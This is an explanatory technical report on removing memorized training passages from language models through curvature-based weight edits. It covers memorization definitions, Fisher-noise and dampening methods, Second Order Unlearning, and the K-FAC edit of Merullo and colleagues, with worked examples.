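# Removing memorized training text from language models by curvature-based and low-rank weight edits

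## What does it mean to remove a memorized passage from a model's weights?

Large language models learn by predicting the next word across enormous collections of text, and they memorize some of that text word for word. A model given the opening of a software licence, a Bible passage or a bestselling novel will sometimes continue with the exact original. Several groups have tried to remove memorized text after training by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. This work is part of machine unlearning, the wider effort to remove the effect of particular data from a trained system.

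The methods differ in how they choose which weights to change. Some use the curvature of the model's error, or how fast its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. Others use singular values, which rank the components of a matrix by size. The central study is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. They deleted low-curvature components from a few layers of an open model without first listing the passages to remove. This sharply reduced the model's recitation of memorized text, but whether it counts as removal depends on how removal is defined.

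### Weights, loss and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of the models discussed here have billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses its weights to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these scores into the probability that each token comes next.

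Most of the weights sit in matrices. As text passes through the model, each token position carries a list of numbers, its activation, which one layer after another updates. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately, and these are the layers that Merullo and colleagues edit. In their model, OLMo-2, an MLP layer has three matrices, named gate, up and down:

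$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The gate and up matrices each turn the activation $x$ into a longer list. The layer applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the gate's list, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (written $\odot$). The down matrix returns the result to the original length. Each row of the gate or up matrix responds to some pattern in the activation. The basic difficulty with editing is that no entry in these matrices is used for only one passage, so changing a row changes the layer's response to every text whose activations contain that row's pattern.

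The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, write it for a sequence $x$ as

$$L_\theta(x) = -\sum_t \log f_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token that actually comes next. The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one per weight. Training takes many small steps against the gradient. The usual picture, which Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* also uses, is a landscape with a height (the loss) at every possible setting of the weights, across which training moves downhill.

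Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which is easier to interpret than the loss itself. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a rise on ordinary text is the standard sign that an edit has damaged the model.

A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the continuation can differ each time.

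### When a passage counts as memorized

Most of this literature uses a definition that goes back to Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a string "extractable with k tokens of context" if it directly follows some k tokens in the training data and the model produces it by greedy decoding when prompted with those k tokens. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, put the same idea in the form now mostly used in this subject. A training sequence of n tokens is (n, k) memorized if the model, prompted with the first k tokens, produces the remaining n − k by greedy decoding.

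Carlini and colleagues illustrate memorization with a phone number. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", split for simplicity into seven tokens: the four words, "555", the hyphen and "6789". The sequence is (7, 4) memorized if greedy decoding from the prompt "My phone number is" produces the last three tokens. Say the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 in turn, each the highest at its step. Greedy decoding then produces the number every time, and plain sampling produces it about 38% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7).

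Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "555" to 0.35, while another token has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, so the sequence no longer counts as memorized, but sampling would still produce the number about 22% of the time.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a real case from *The Great Gatsby* in which greedy decoding from Meta's Llama 1 13B misses the true continuation, although sampling can reach it. Greedy decoding can also produce text that sampling would almost never produce. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a 50-token greedy path whose first token has probability 99% and every later one 1%, so the whole path has a probability of about $10^{-98}$. A greedy match on known training text is still widely accepted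 as evidence of memorization, but a greedy miss is much weaker evidence that the text has been removed from the weights.

Researchers choose the lengths n and k. Merullo and colleagues prompt with 64 tokens and require the next 48, so n is 112. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a study of pruning attention heads, keeps the greedy exact-match rule but uses a prompt and continuation of equal length. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also keeps the rule, with 32 tokens for each, but questions whether such a strict match gives a robust definition. Prompt length greatly affects how much text can be extracted. On a sample weighted toward duplicated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

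### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

A model prompted with "The capital of France is" will output "Paris" under greedy decoding. That sentence surely occurs in the training data, so the model has memorized it under a strict reading of the definition, but nobody wants an edit to delete that knowledge. Merullo and colleagues use the same example to show that a model can hold a specific piece of information without tying it to any particular wording. The model can also use this fact to answer a quiz question, whereas reciting a paragraph depends on its exact words.

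Long continuations help to separate memorization from knowledge and fluency, which alone rarely yield fifty correct tokens in a row. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 comparable passages from articles that postdate that data. The model completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent recitation was only predictability. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the latter came from a single match on text that turned out to have been in the training data. Short tests are therefore somewhat suspect, including one that Merullo and colleagues use, which covers only the last eight tokens of famous quotations.

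### How much current models recite

When prompts come from randomly chosen training documents, models typically reproduce the true continuation about 1% of the time. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents, sampled ten continuations of each, and searched the model's whole training corpus for matches. The true next 50 tokens appeared in 1.28% of the continuations, while 9.0% contained a 50-token stretch from somewhere in the corpus, usually from a different document.

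That second figure fell to 0.8% when the prompts were everyday sentences. With no prompt, it rose to 41.4%, and most of the output was coding exercises and other code.

Rates vary widely around these averages. Models are far more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in the training data. For Comma, a smaller open model in the same study, the rate was 0.9% for sequences that occur once and 48.5% for those that occur ten times or more, though the second group had only 26 prompts. Some famous books are extreme cases. According to Goodfire, Llama 3.1 70B can generate the whole of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim, from a chapter heading and two words.

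### Why retraining is the reference

People usually want a passage removed for privacy or copyright reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that this reading is still disputed. The copyright concern is that a model may output protected text to users, or that the model itself may count as a copy.

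The clean way to remove a memorized passage is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch, because text that was never in the data cannot have shaped the weights. Bogen and colleagues note that the field calls this the "gold standard". It is expensive, because every new request would mean discarding the finished model and training again. Sakarvadia and colleagues call it computationally impractical to do this each time someone finds a recited passage.

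Even so, the retrained model is a useful standard for judging an edit. A model that never trained on a passage predicts it about as well as other unseen text of the same kind, so an ideal edit would reduce the passage's probability to that level, not to zero.

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou show that a model can appear to have forgotten a set of passages on average while still remembering some of them. They took 32 passages of 200 tokens that were easy to extract from GPT-Neo, an older open model family, and raised the loss on them until the model's average accuracy at predicting the next token was no higher than on unseen text (about 33%). The model still predicted more than 60% of tokens correctly in five of the passages. In eight others, accuracy had dropped below 10%, which is also a problem because abnormally bad predictions can reveal a passage to anyone who has the weights.

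Retraining also has limits. Someone has to decide what to remove, and a passage may survive elsewhere in the training data in quotations and near-copies. Even a clean training set doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce the text. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a particular phone number could still generate it from what it has learned about phone numbers.

### What an edit has to achieve

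Weight edits are meant to approximate the retrained model with a small fraction of the compute. They usually rely on a forget set, which holds the passages to erase, and a retain set, which holds text on which the model should behave as before. BalancedSubnet, the method Merullo and colleagues compare with their own, uses both sets to learn which individual weights to set to zero.

A targeted edit works from such a list of passages. It suits a publisher's complaint or a deletion request, where somebody can name the text. An untargeted edit aims to reduce recitation in general, including of passages that nobody has found yet. The K-FAC edit of Merullo and colleagues, named for its method of estimating curvature, is untargeted, although they used some known memorized sequences to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove from each. An untargeted edit is not certain to remove any particular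 passage, and Goodfire concedes that "some memorized examples might slip through".

Either kind of edit must stop the model from producing the passage, preserve the model's other abilities, and make the passage hard to recover with a different prompt, another decoding rule or a little more training. The third requirement is the easiest to leave out. Sakarvadia and colleagues don't include it in their four requirements for a practical method, which are that it should stop verbatim recitation, preserve performance on unrelated tasks, use little compute, and work regardless of the model and data.

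That third demand distinguishes removing information from suppressing an output. A filter that blocks a song lyric before it reaches the user only suppresses the output, because the weights are unchanged and anyone who can download them can run the model without the filter. Model editing does change the weights, but Bogen and colleagues still class it as output suppression. They reserve "removal" for retraining, for methods that give the same guarantee with less retraining, and for approximations that come with a proof of similarity to a retrained model. Even when an edit deletes parts of a weight matrix, the evidence that it worked is almost always that the model stopped producing the passage, which can happen while the weights still encode it.

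Cooper and colleagues show how wide that gap can be in an unedited model. Llama 3.1 70B assigned the true text of 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it gave to any original passage in a later book by the same author, which is evidence that it had memorized that text. Only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. An edit could reduce the 12.3% to zero and leave much of the 68.5% in place. Merullo and colleagues make "no claims about fully removing memories from models" and expect that memorized text would tend to resurface after further training.

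Courts have begun to face the same distinction, and they disagree. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated memorization inside the model as an act of reproduction in its own right, separate from showing the lyrics to a user. A UK court had rejected a comparable claim about the image generator Stable Diffusion because it found that the model's weights do not store protected works, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. Most of the law is still open in the United States. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts a functional test there, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented defendants in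 some of these cases.) Good suppression might be enough under that test, but the Munich ruling would make it harder for a developer to argue that a passage is gone from the model because the model no longer outputs it.

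## How was curvature first used to make a network forget?

Deleting weights from a network requires an estimate of how much damage each deletion will do, and curvature provides one. Researchers used curvature to shrink neural networks about thirty years before anyone used it to make them forget.

### What a change to the weights costs

Suppose that training has finished and someone shifts the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$, which holds one number per weight. A second-order Taylor expansion estimates the new loss:

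$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. The diagonal entries are therefore the curvatures along single weights, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, because otherwise more training would still lower the loss. The middle term then drops out:

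$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Changing a single weight raises the loss by about half the curvature times the square of the change. Changing a weight with curvature 16 by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.08, while the same change to a weight with curvature 0.0001 raises it by about 0.0000005. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a weight can be a large one.

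The formula entered the field through pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. Optimal Brain Damage, proposed by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla in 1989, removes the weights whose deletion is estimated to increase the loss least. Deleting weight $i$ changes it by $-\theta_i$, so if the off-diagonal entries of $H$ are ignored, the formula gives an increase in loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\theta_i^2$. Optimal Brain Surgeon, published by Babak Hassibi, David Stork and Gregory Wolff in 1993, keeps the off-diagonal entries and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletion. With the best adjustment, the increase becomes $\theta_i^2 / (2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$.

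### The Fisher matrix as a substitute

The Hessian of a large network is out of reach. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, and second derivatives are expensive to compute in the first place. Most of the work on forgetting uses the Fisher information matrix instead, which needs only first derivatives:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

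To compute the Fisher matrix, one takes an input $x$ from the data, draws an output $y$ from the model's own predictions, and computes the gradient of its log-probability. Multiplying that gradient by itself forms a matrix, which is then averaged over many draws. For a language model, $x$ is the preceding text and $y$ is the next token. Many implementations instead use the output that occurs in the data, which gives the "empirical" Fisher matrix.

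The full Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so people often keep only its diagonal, which holds the average squared gradient for each weight. This value is large if small changes to the weight strongly affect the model's predictions on the data, and close to zero if they hardly matter. The diagonal is useful for forgetting because the same weight can have a high value on one set of texts and a low value on another.

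### Scrambling the weights that retained data do not need

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used the Fisher matrix to make image classifiers forget some of their training pictures. They aimed for an edited network that even an attacker with full access to the weights could not distinguish from one retrained without those pictures.

The Newton step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - B^{-1}\nabla L_r(\theta)$, where $L_r$ is the loss on the retained data and $B$ is its Hessian. If $L_r$ were exactly quadratic, one step would reach its lowest point, where retraining would also end. Real losses are not quadratic, so the step misses that point by an unknown amount, and Golatkar and colleagues used random noise to mask the error.

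How much noise to add depends on the curvature. Along a direction with curvature $b$, noise with standard deviation $s$ raises the retained loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}bs^2$ on average. It also reduces the information that an attacker can recover, for which they derive an upper bound of $\sigma^2/(2s^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the miss. With a setting $\lambda$ for how much forgetting matters, the quantity to minimize is

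$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,b s^2 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2}$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $s^4 = \lambda\sigma^2/b$, so the noise should grow with the inverse fourth root of the curvature.

In practice they used the diagonal Fisher matrix of the retained data in place of $B$. The diagonal proved too crude for the Newton step, so they dropped the step and kept the noise:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + (\lambda\sigma^2)^{1/4}\, F_i^{-1/4}\, n_i$$

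where each $n_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

If two weights have Fisher values of 16 and 0.0001, and the shared factor $(\lambda\sigma^2)^{1/4}$ is 1, the first weight gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second gets noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise on the second weight is 20 times larger, but the expected increase in loss on the retained data is 400 times smaller (0.005 against 2). This noise erases anything about the forgotten pictures that depended on the second weight, while predictions on the retained pictures barely change.

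In an appendix, Golatkar and colleagues report that $F^{-1/2}$ estimated the right noise better than the fourth root did in their experiments. With that exponent, the two factors would be 0.25 and 100.

The main tests used a small convolutional network. One test tried to make it forget 100 pictures of a single class from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The unedited network classified all 100 correctly. The noised network got 23.3% wrong, fairly close to the retrained reference's 19.3%. However, the noise also raised the error on retained pictures from 0% to 8.0% and on new pictures from 14.4% to 19.8%. On a set of celebrity faces, the noise removed too little. The noised network got 8.0% of the forgotten pictures wrong, compared with 15.3% for the retrained reference. The noised networks took longer to relearn the forgotten pictures than networks treated with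 simpler methods.

The theory gave an upper bound on the information left in the weights. For the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the bound was about 33,000 nats, or some 330 nats per picture (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so a lot of detail could still survive.

The method also works only if the original and retrained weights are close together. Golatkar and colleagues kept them close by pretraining the network on other pictures and then fine-tuning it on the set that included the pictures to be forgotten. Their bound does not cover the pretraining data, which is a serious gap for language models because the passages people want removed usually come from pretraining.

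### Too much noise

A year later, the same group tested the method in *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) by fine-tuning networks on 500 pictures and trying to forget 25 of them. The original and retrained weights were so far apart that hiding the difference took a lot of noise, which also erased much of what the network had learned from the retained pictures. To limit this damage, they developed a method that first moves the weights toward the retrained solution, using a linear approximation of the network, and then needs less noise. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of retained examples, so they ran it only on small datasets.

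They also described a more basic limit of curvature. When a network has more weights than training examples, its weights can move in many directions without changing its outputs on those examples. The Hessian is zero along those directions, so it can't be inverted or used to determine where along them retraining would have ended.

In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) reported a more complete failure when they used Fisher noise to remove one of the 20 classes in another version of the CIFAR pictures. Accuracy on the retained classes fell to 5.76%, roughly the level of random guessing, compared with 82.11% for a retrained model. The noise method also took 5,871 seconds, while retraining took 441. The settings may explain some of the collapse, because the amount of noise is adjustable and Golatkar and colleagues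 had lost far less accuracy in their own first tests.

### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster and colleagues proposed a method that leaves most weights alone. It compares each weight's Fisher value on the forget set with its value on all the training data, and shrinks the weight only if the first is much larger:

$$\theta_i' = \begin{cases} \min\!\left(\dfrac{c\,F_i^{\text{all}}}{F_i^{\text{forget}}},\, 1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_i^{\text{forget}} > \alpha F_i^{\text{all}} \\[2ex] \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

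The threshold $\alpha$ determines which weights to change, and the constant $c$ determines how strongly to change them. The developer needs to calculate the Fisher values for the full data only once, and can then discard the data and reuse the values for every new request.

For most of their image tests, Foster and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and $c$ to 1. A weight whose Fisher value is 8 times as high on the forget set then stays unchanged, while one whose value is 40 times as high shrinks to a fortieth of its size. Every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value, so dampening nearly deletes it.

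The method worked well for forgetting whole classes. To make a ResNet-18 classifier forget rockets, one of 100 classes, it changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. Foster and colleagues ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. The attack identified 93.4% of the rocket pictures as training data before the edit and 2.2% after, close to the 1.0% for the retrained reference model.

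Forgetting one memorized passage is more like forgetting scattered individual examples than forgetting a class, and the evidence that dampening works on individual examples is much weaker. When the target was 100 random pictures, the attack rate was 75.8% for the unedited model, 74.2% for the retrained reference and 72.7% after dampening. The unedited model was already within 1.6 percentage points of the retrained reference, so a method that changed nothing would also have passed this test.

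In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleted data disappears from a network's output. They trained small networks to assign a probability to every pairing of a color with a shape, then requested the deletion of one pairing at a time and checked samples of the output for its absence. With 16 pairings, their check detected the deletion in 99.98% of trials after retraining but only 2.16% after dampening, about the same as the 2.18% with no edit. They tried dampening at only one setting and on toy networks rather than language models, but the result suggests that few weights may matter mainly to a single example.

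The method also uses one threshold for the whole network. *FiCABU* (2025), a paper on unlearning hardware, calls this a limitation. A later variant divides each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains that this stops layers with naturally large gradients from dominating the selection.

### Dampening a language model

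Dampening has been tested on language models, but the available results measure knowledge rather than recitation. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and compared methods for removing such knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reproduces the scores. After dampening, the model answered 35.0% of the cybersecurity questions correctly and 40.7% of those in MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. The unedited model scored 44.0% and 58.1%, according to *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026). Dampening therefore lowered the cybersecurity score by 9 points and the general knowledge score by more than 17.

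RMU, which trains the model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text, did far better on the same model. According to *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), RMU lowered the cybersecurity score to 28.2%, near the 25% expected from guessing, and left MMLU at 57.1%.

Later papers have used dampening as a baseline. *FALCON* (2025), for example, adapted it by computing the gradients from log-perplexity and searched over 20 combinations of threshold and constant. None of these comparisons measures whether dampening stops a model from reproducing a memorized passage.

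### Second Order Unlearning

Second Order Unlearning, which Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the first curvature method in this report that was tested directly on recitation. It reverses the approach of Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method that estimates how much deleting each weight would raise the loss on ordinary training data, then deletes the weights that matter least. Second Order Unlearning makes this estimate on the memorized sequences and deletes the weights that matter most to them.

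For each layer, the method estimates the inverse Fisher matrix in blocks, using gradients on the memorized sequences. It then gives each weight the Optimal Brain Surgeon score, $\theta_i^2/(2[F^{-1}]_{ii})$, and sets the highest-scoring weights in the whole model to zero. It does not adjust the remaining weights, although the score is derived for the case where they are adjusted.

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested it on TinyMem, their set of small models with deliberately planted sequences. Some models learned arithmetic sequences and others learned Wikipedia text. The planted sequences were either "noise" sequences, in which some tokens differ slightly from the correct ones, or "backdoor" sequences, in which a trigger is followed by one token repeated to the end. The results below are for four-layer models.

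| Model and planted sequences | Share of planted sequences recited | Performance on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, noise | 34.73% → 0.81% | accuracy 96.98% → 87.02% |
| Arithmetic, backdoor | 99.50% → 49.14% | accuracy 96.97% → 76.11% |
| Wikipedia, noise | 13.06% → 1.34% | perplexity 56.87 → 58.89 |
| Wikipedia, backdoor | 100% → 100% | perplexity 63.15 → 63.13 |

The third row is a decent result, since most of the recitation disappeared and perplexity rose by about 2. In the first row, the model lost nearly ten points of accuracy. In the last row, the edit changed almost nothing. That row shows the best of six deletion fractions, from 0.001% to 10% of the weights, under a scoring rule that heavily penalized runs with no reduction in recitation. Under that rule, a run that removed even a few backdoors would have been chosen unless it at least doubled perplexity. So the method either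 could not find the backdoor weights or could not delete them without badly damaging the model.

One likely reason is that the method scores weights without using any other text. A weight can be vital to both a memorized sequence and ordinary prediction, and it would score just as high as one vital only to the sequence. Sakarvadia and colleagues also suspect that their approximation of the Hessian hurt performance. Even with the approximation, the method took 5 to 16 minutes on models with fewer than 10 million weights. They left it out of their tests on models with billions of weights because it needed too much time and memory.

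### What a diagonal leaves out

Fisher noise and dampening both treat each weight separately, and weights in a network do not act separately. Consider an output $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ whose two inputs are nearly always similar. Raising $\theta_1$ and lowering $\theta_2$ by the same amount hardly changes the output, while raising both changes it a lot. With a squared-error loss and suitably scaled inputs, the Hessian might be

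$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both weights by 1 then raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9$, while raising one and lowering the other raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 1.8) = 0.1$. Using only the diagonal gives an increase of 1 for either change, which underestimates the effect of the first and misses that the second has little effect.

This matters for forgetting because a memorized passage may depend on a particular combination of many weights, none of which stands out. A diagonal method can then only change the weights individually, which also affects everything else they do. Luo and colleagues saw something like this when they tried a one-step deletion using the diagonal Fisher matrix. With 16 pairings, their check detected the requested deletion in 63% of trials, but it also falsely flagged some pairings that should have stayed, at rates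 of up to 71%. With 256 pairings, detection fell to 2.4%, barely above the rate for the unedited network. They did not run the same step with a fuller matrix, so the missing interactions may not be the only cause.

Second Order Unlearning accounts for some interactions between weights when it scores them, but it still deletes them one at a time. The alternative is to delete a direction, which is a fixed combination of many weights. This requires a curvature estimate that includes off-diagonal entries but is still small enough to store. Golatkar and colleagues had already named the Kronecker-factored approximation (K-FAC) in 2019 as a better choice than the diagonal they used, and Merullo and colleagues built their edit on it six years later.

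## How does the K-FAC edit work?

The two changes in the last example, raising both weights together and raising one while lowering the other, lie along the Hessian's eigenvectors. The curvatures in those directions, 1.9 and 0.1, are its eigenvalues. The predicted increase in loss from moving along both eigenvectors is the sum of the increases from moving along each one separately. An edit can therefore score and delete eigenvectors one at a time, without the errors that a diagonal method makes when it treats single weights this way.

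Merullo and colleagues estimate the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix for each MLP matrix in a language model, rewrite the weights as a sum of components along those eigenvectors, and delete the components with low curvature. Goodfire compares the procedure to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The K-FAC edit is instead meant to find the directions that most affect the loss.

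### Building the curvature estimate

Take one weight matrix $W$, such as the gate matrix of an MLP layer. It turns an input activation $a$ into an output $s = Wa$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, gives the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight in row $k$ and column $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{kl}} = g_k\, a_l$$

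The Fisher matrix averages products of these gradients over many tokens. Its entry for the weights $W_{kl}$ and $W_{mn}$ is $\mathbb{E}[g_k a_l\, g_m a_n]$. In OLMo-2 7B, the gate matrix has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 45 million weights. Its Fisher matrix would have about $2 \times 10^{15}$ entries and take up about 8 petabytes.

K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

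$$\mathbb{E}[g_k g_m\, a_l a_n] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_k g_m]\;\mathbb{E}[a_l a_n]$$

For the whole matrix, this becomes

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $G$ by every entry of $A$, so these two matrices are enough to build the large one. Merullo and colleagues call $G$ and $A$ covariance matrices, although they do not subtract the averages of $a$ and $g$ first. For the gate matrix, $G$ and $A$ together have about 138 million entries, which fit in roughly half a gigabyte.

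To compute the two matrices, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens from OLMo's training mixtures, in sequences of 512 tokens. They recorded the activation $a$ and the gradient $g$ at every position except the last in each sequence, then averaged $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ separately over those positions.

To compute the loss and its gradient, the K-FAC edit samples the next token from the model's own predictions, as the definition of the Fisher matrix requires. Sampling also gives K-FAC's shortcut some support, because the gradient then averages to zero for any given text, which makes activations and gradients uncorrelated. But the shortcut needs the products $a_l a_n$ to be uncorrelated with the products $g_k g_m$, and nothing guarantees this in a real model.

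K-FAC also ignores interactions between different weight matrices. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling models through their activations, states this assumption for the same approximation. The position-by-position averaging ignores correlations between gradients at different positions in the same text, even though the same weights act at every position.

### Choosing what to delete

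Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. Each $\lambda_i$ is the average squared gradient along $u_i$, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to the matrix's output in that direction. Each $\mu_j$ is the average squared activation along $v_j$, so it measures how strongly ordinary text activates that input direction.

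Every pair of these vectors gives an eigenvector of $G \otimes A$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Two eigendecompositions of manageable size therefore provide an estimated curvature for all 45 million directions. The edit then rewrites $W$ in terms of the pairs:

$$C = U_G^\top W U_A, \qquad W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

The eigenvectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the columns of $U_G$ and $U_A$, and the coefficient $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$ is the strength of one component of $W$. That component multiplies the amount of $v_j$ in the input by $C_{ij}$ and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The components add up to the original matrix, so the weights have not changed yet.

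Merullo and colleagues call the product $\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$ the pair's curvature mass. The total mass is

$$M_{\text{tot}} = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j \mu_j\Big)$$

The edit sorts the pairs from largest mass to smallest and keeps them until their combined mass reaches a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the total. It sets the coefficients of all other pairs to zero and transforms back:

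$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{kept}} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

The new matrix replaces the old one and has the same shape, so the edited model is neither smaller nor faster. The edit deletes components of the matrix, but most individual weights end up with new nonzero values.

An edit with a $\rho$ of 60% can delete far more than 40% of the pairs, because $\rho$ is a share of the total mass and not of the number of pairs. Suppose $G$ and $A$ each had 1,000 eigenvalues that fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 8,500 of the million pairs would then hold 60% of the mass, and the edit would delete the other 99% of the pairs.

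### A two-by-two example

Take a matrix whose eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, so that its coefficients are just its entries:

$$W = C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, the gradient eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and the activation eigenvalues are 0.1 and 4. The last column below gives the quadratic prediction of how much deleting a component raises the loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$.

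| Row, column | Curvature mass | Coefficient | Predicted cost of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 | 1 |

The total mass is 6.15. With $\rho = 0.9$, the edit must keep a mass of at least 5.535. The largest pair provides 4 and the next brings the sum to 6, so the edit keeps only these two pairs. This keeps the entry with value 1 and deletes the entry with value 3, which is predicted to increase the loss by 0.45. The edit deletes the larger weight because ordinary text barely activates its input direction.

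With $\rho = 0.6$, the setting that Merullo and colleagues chose for their language model, the edit has to keep a mass of only 3.69. It therefore keeps just the pair with mass 4, whose coefficient is zero, and the whole matrix becomes zero. The predicted increase in loss rises to 1.45. Coefficients in a real matrix are almost never exactly zero, but much of the mass the edit keeps can still come from high-mass pairs that contribute little to the weights.

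### Should the ranking include the size of the weights?

This happens because the ranking does not depend on $C$, whereas the predicted increase in loss depends on its square. If the 3 in the example were a 5, the predicted increase from deleting it would be 1.25, more than from deleting the 1, but the edit would still delete the 5 first.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, derive a bound that makes the same point. Their method trains new behaviour into a model, or unwanted behaviour out of it, while restricting the changes to low-curvature directions so that other abilities survive. If every direction in a change $\Delta W$ has curvature at most $\kappa$, the predicted rise in loss is at most

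$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2$$

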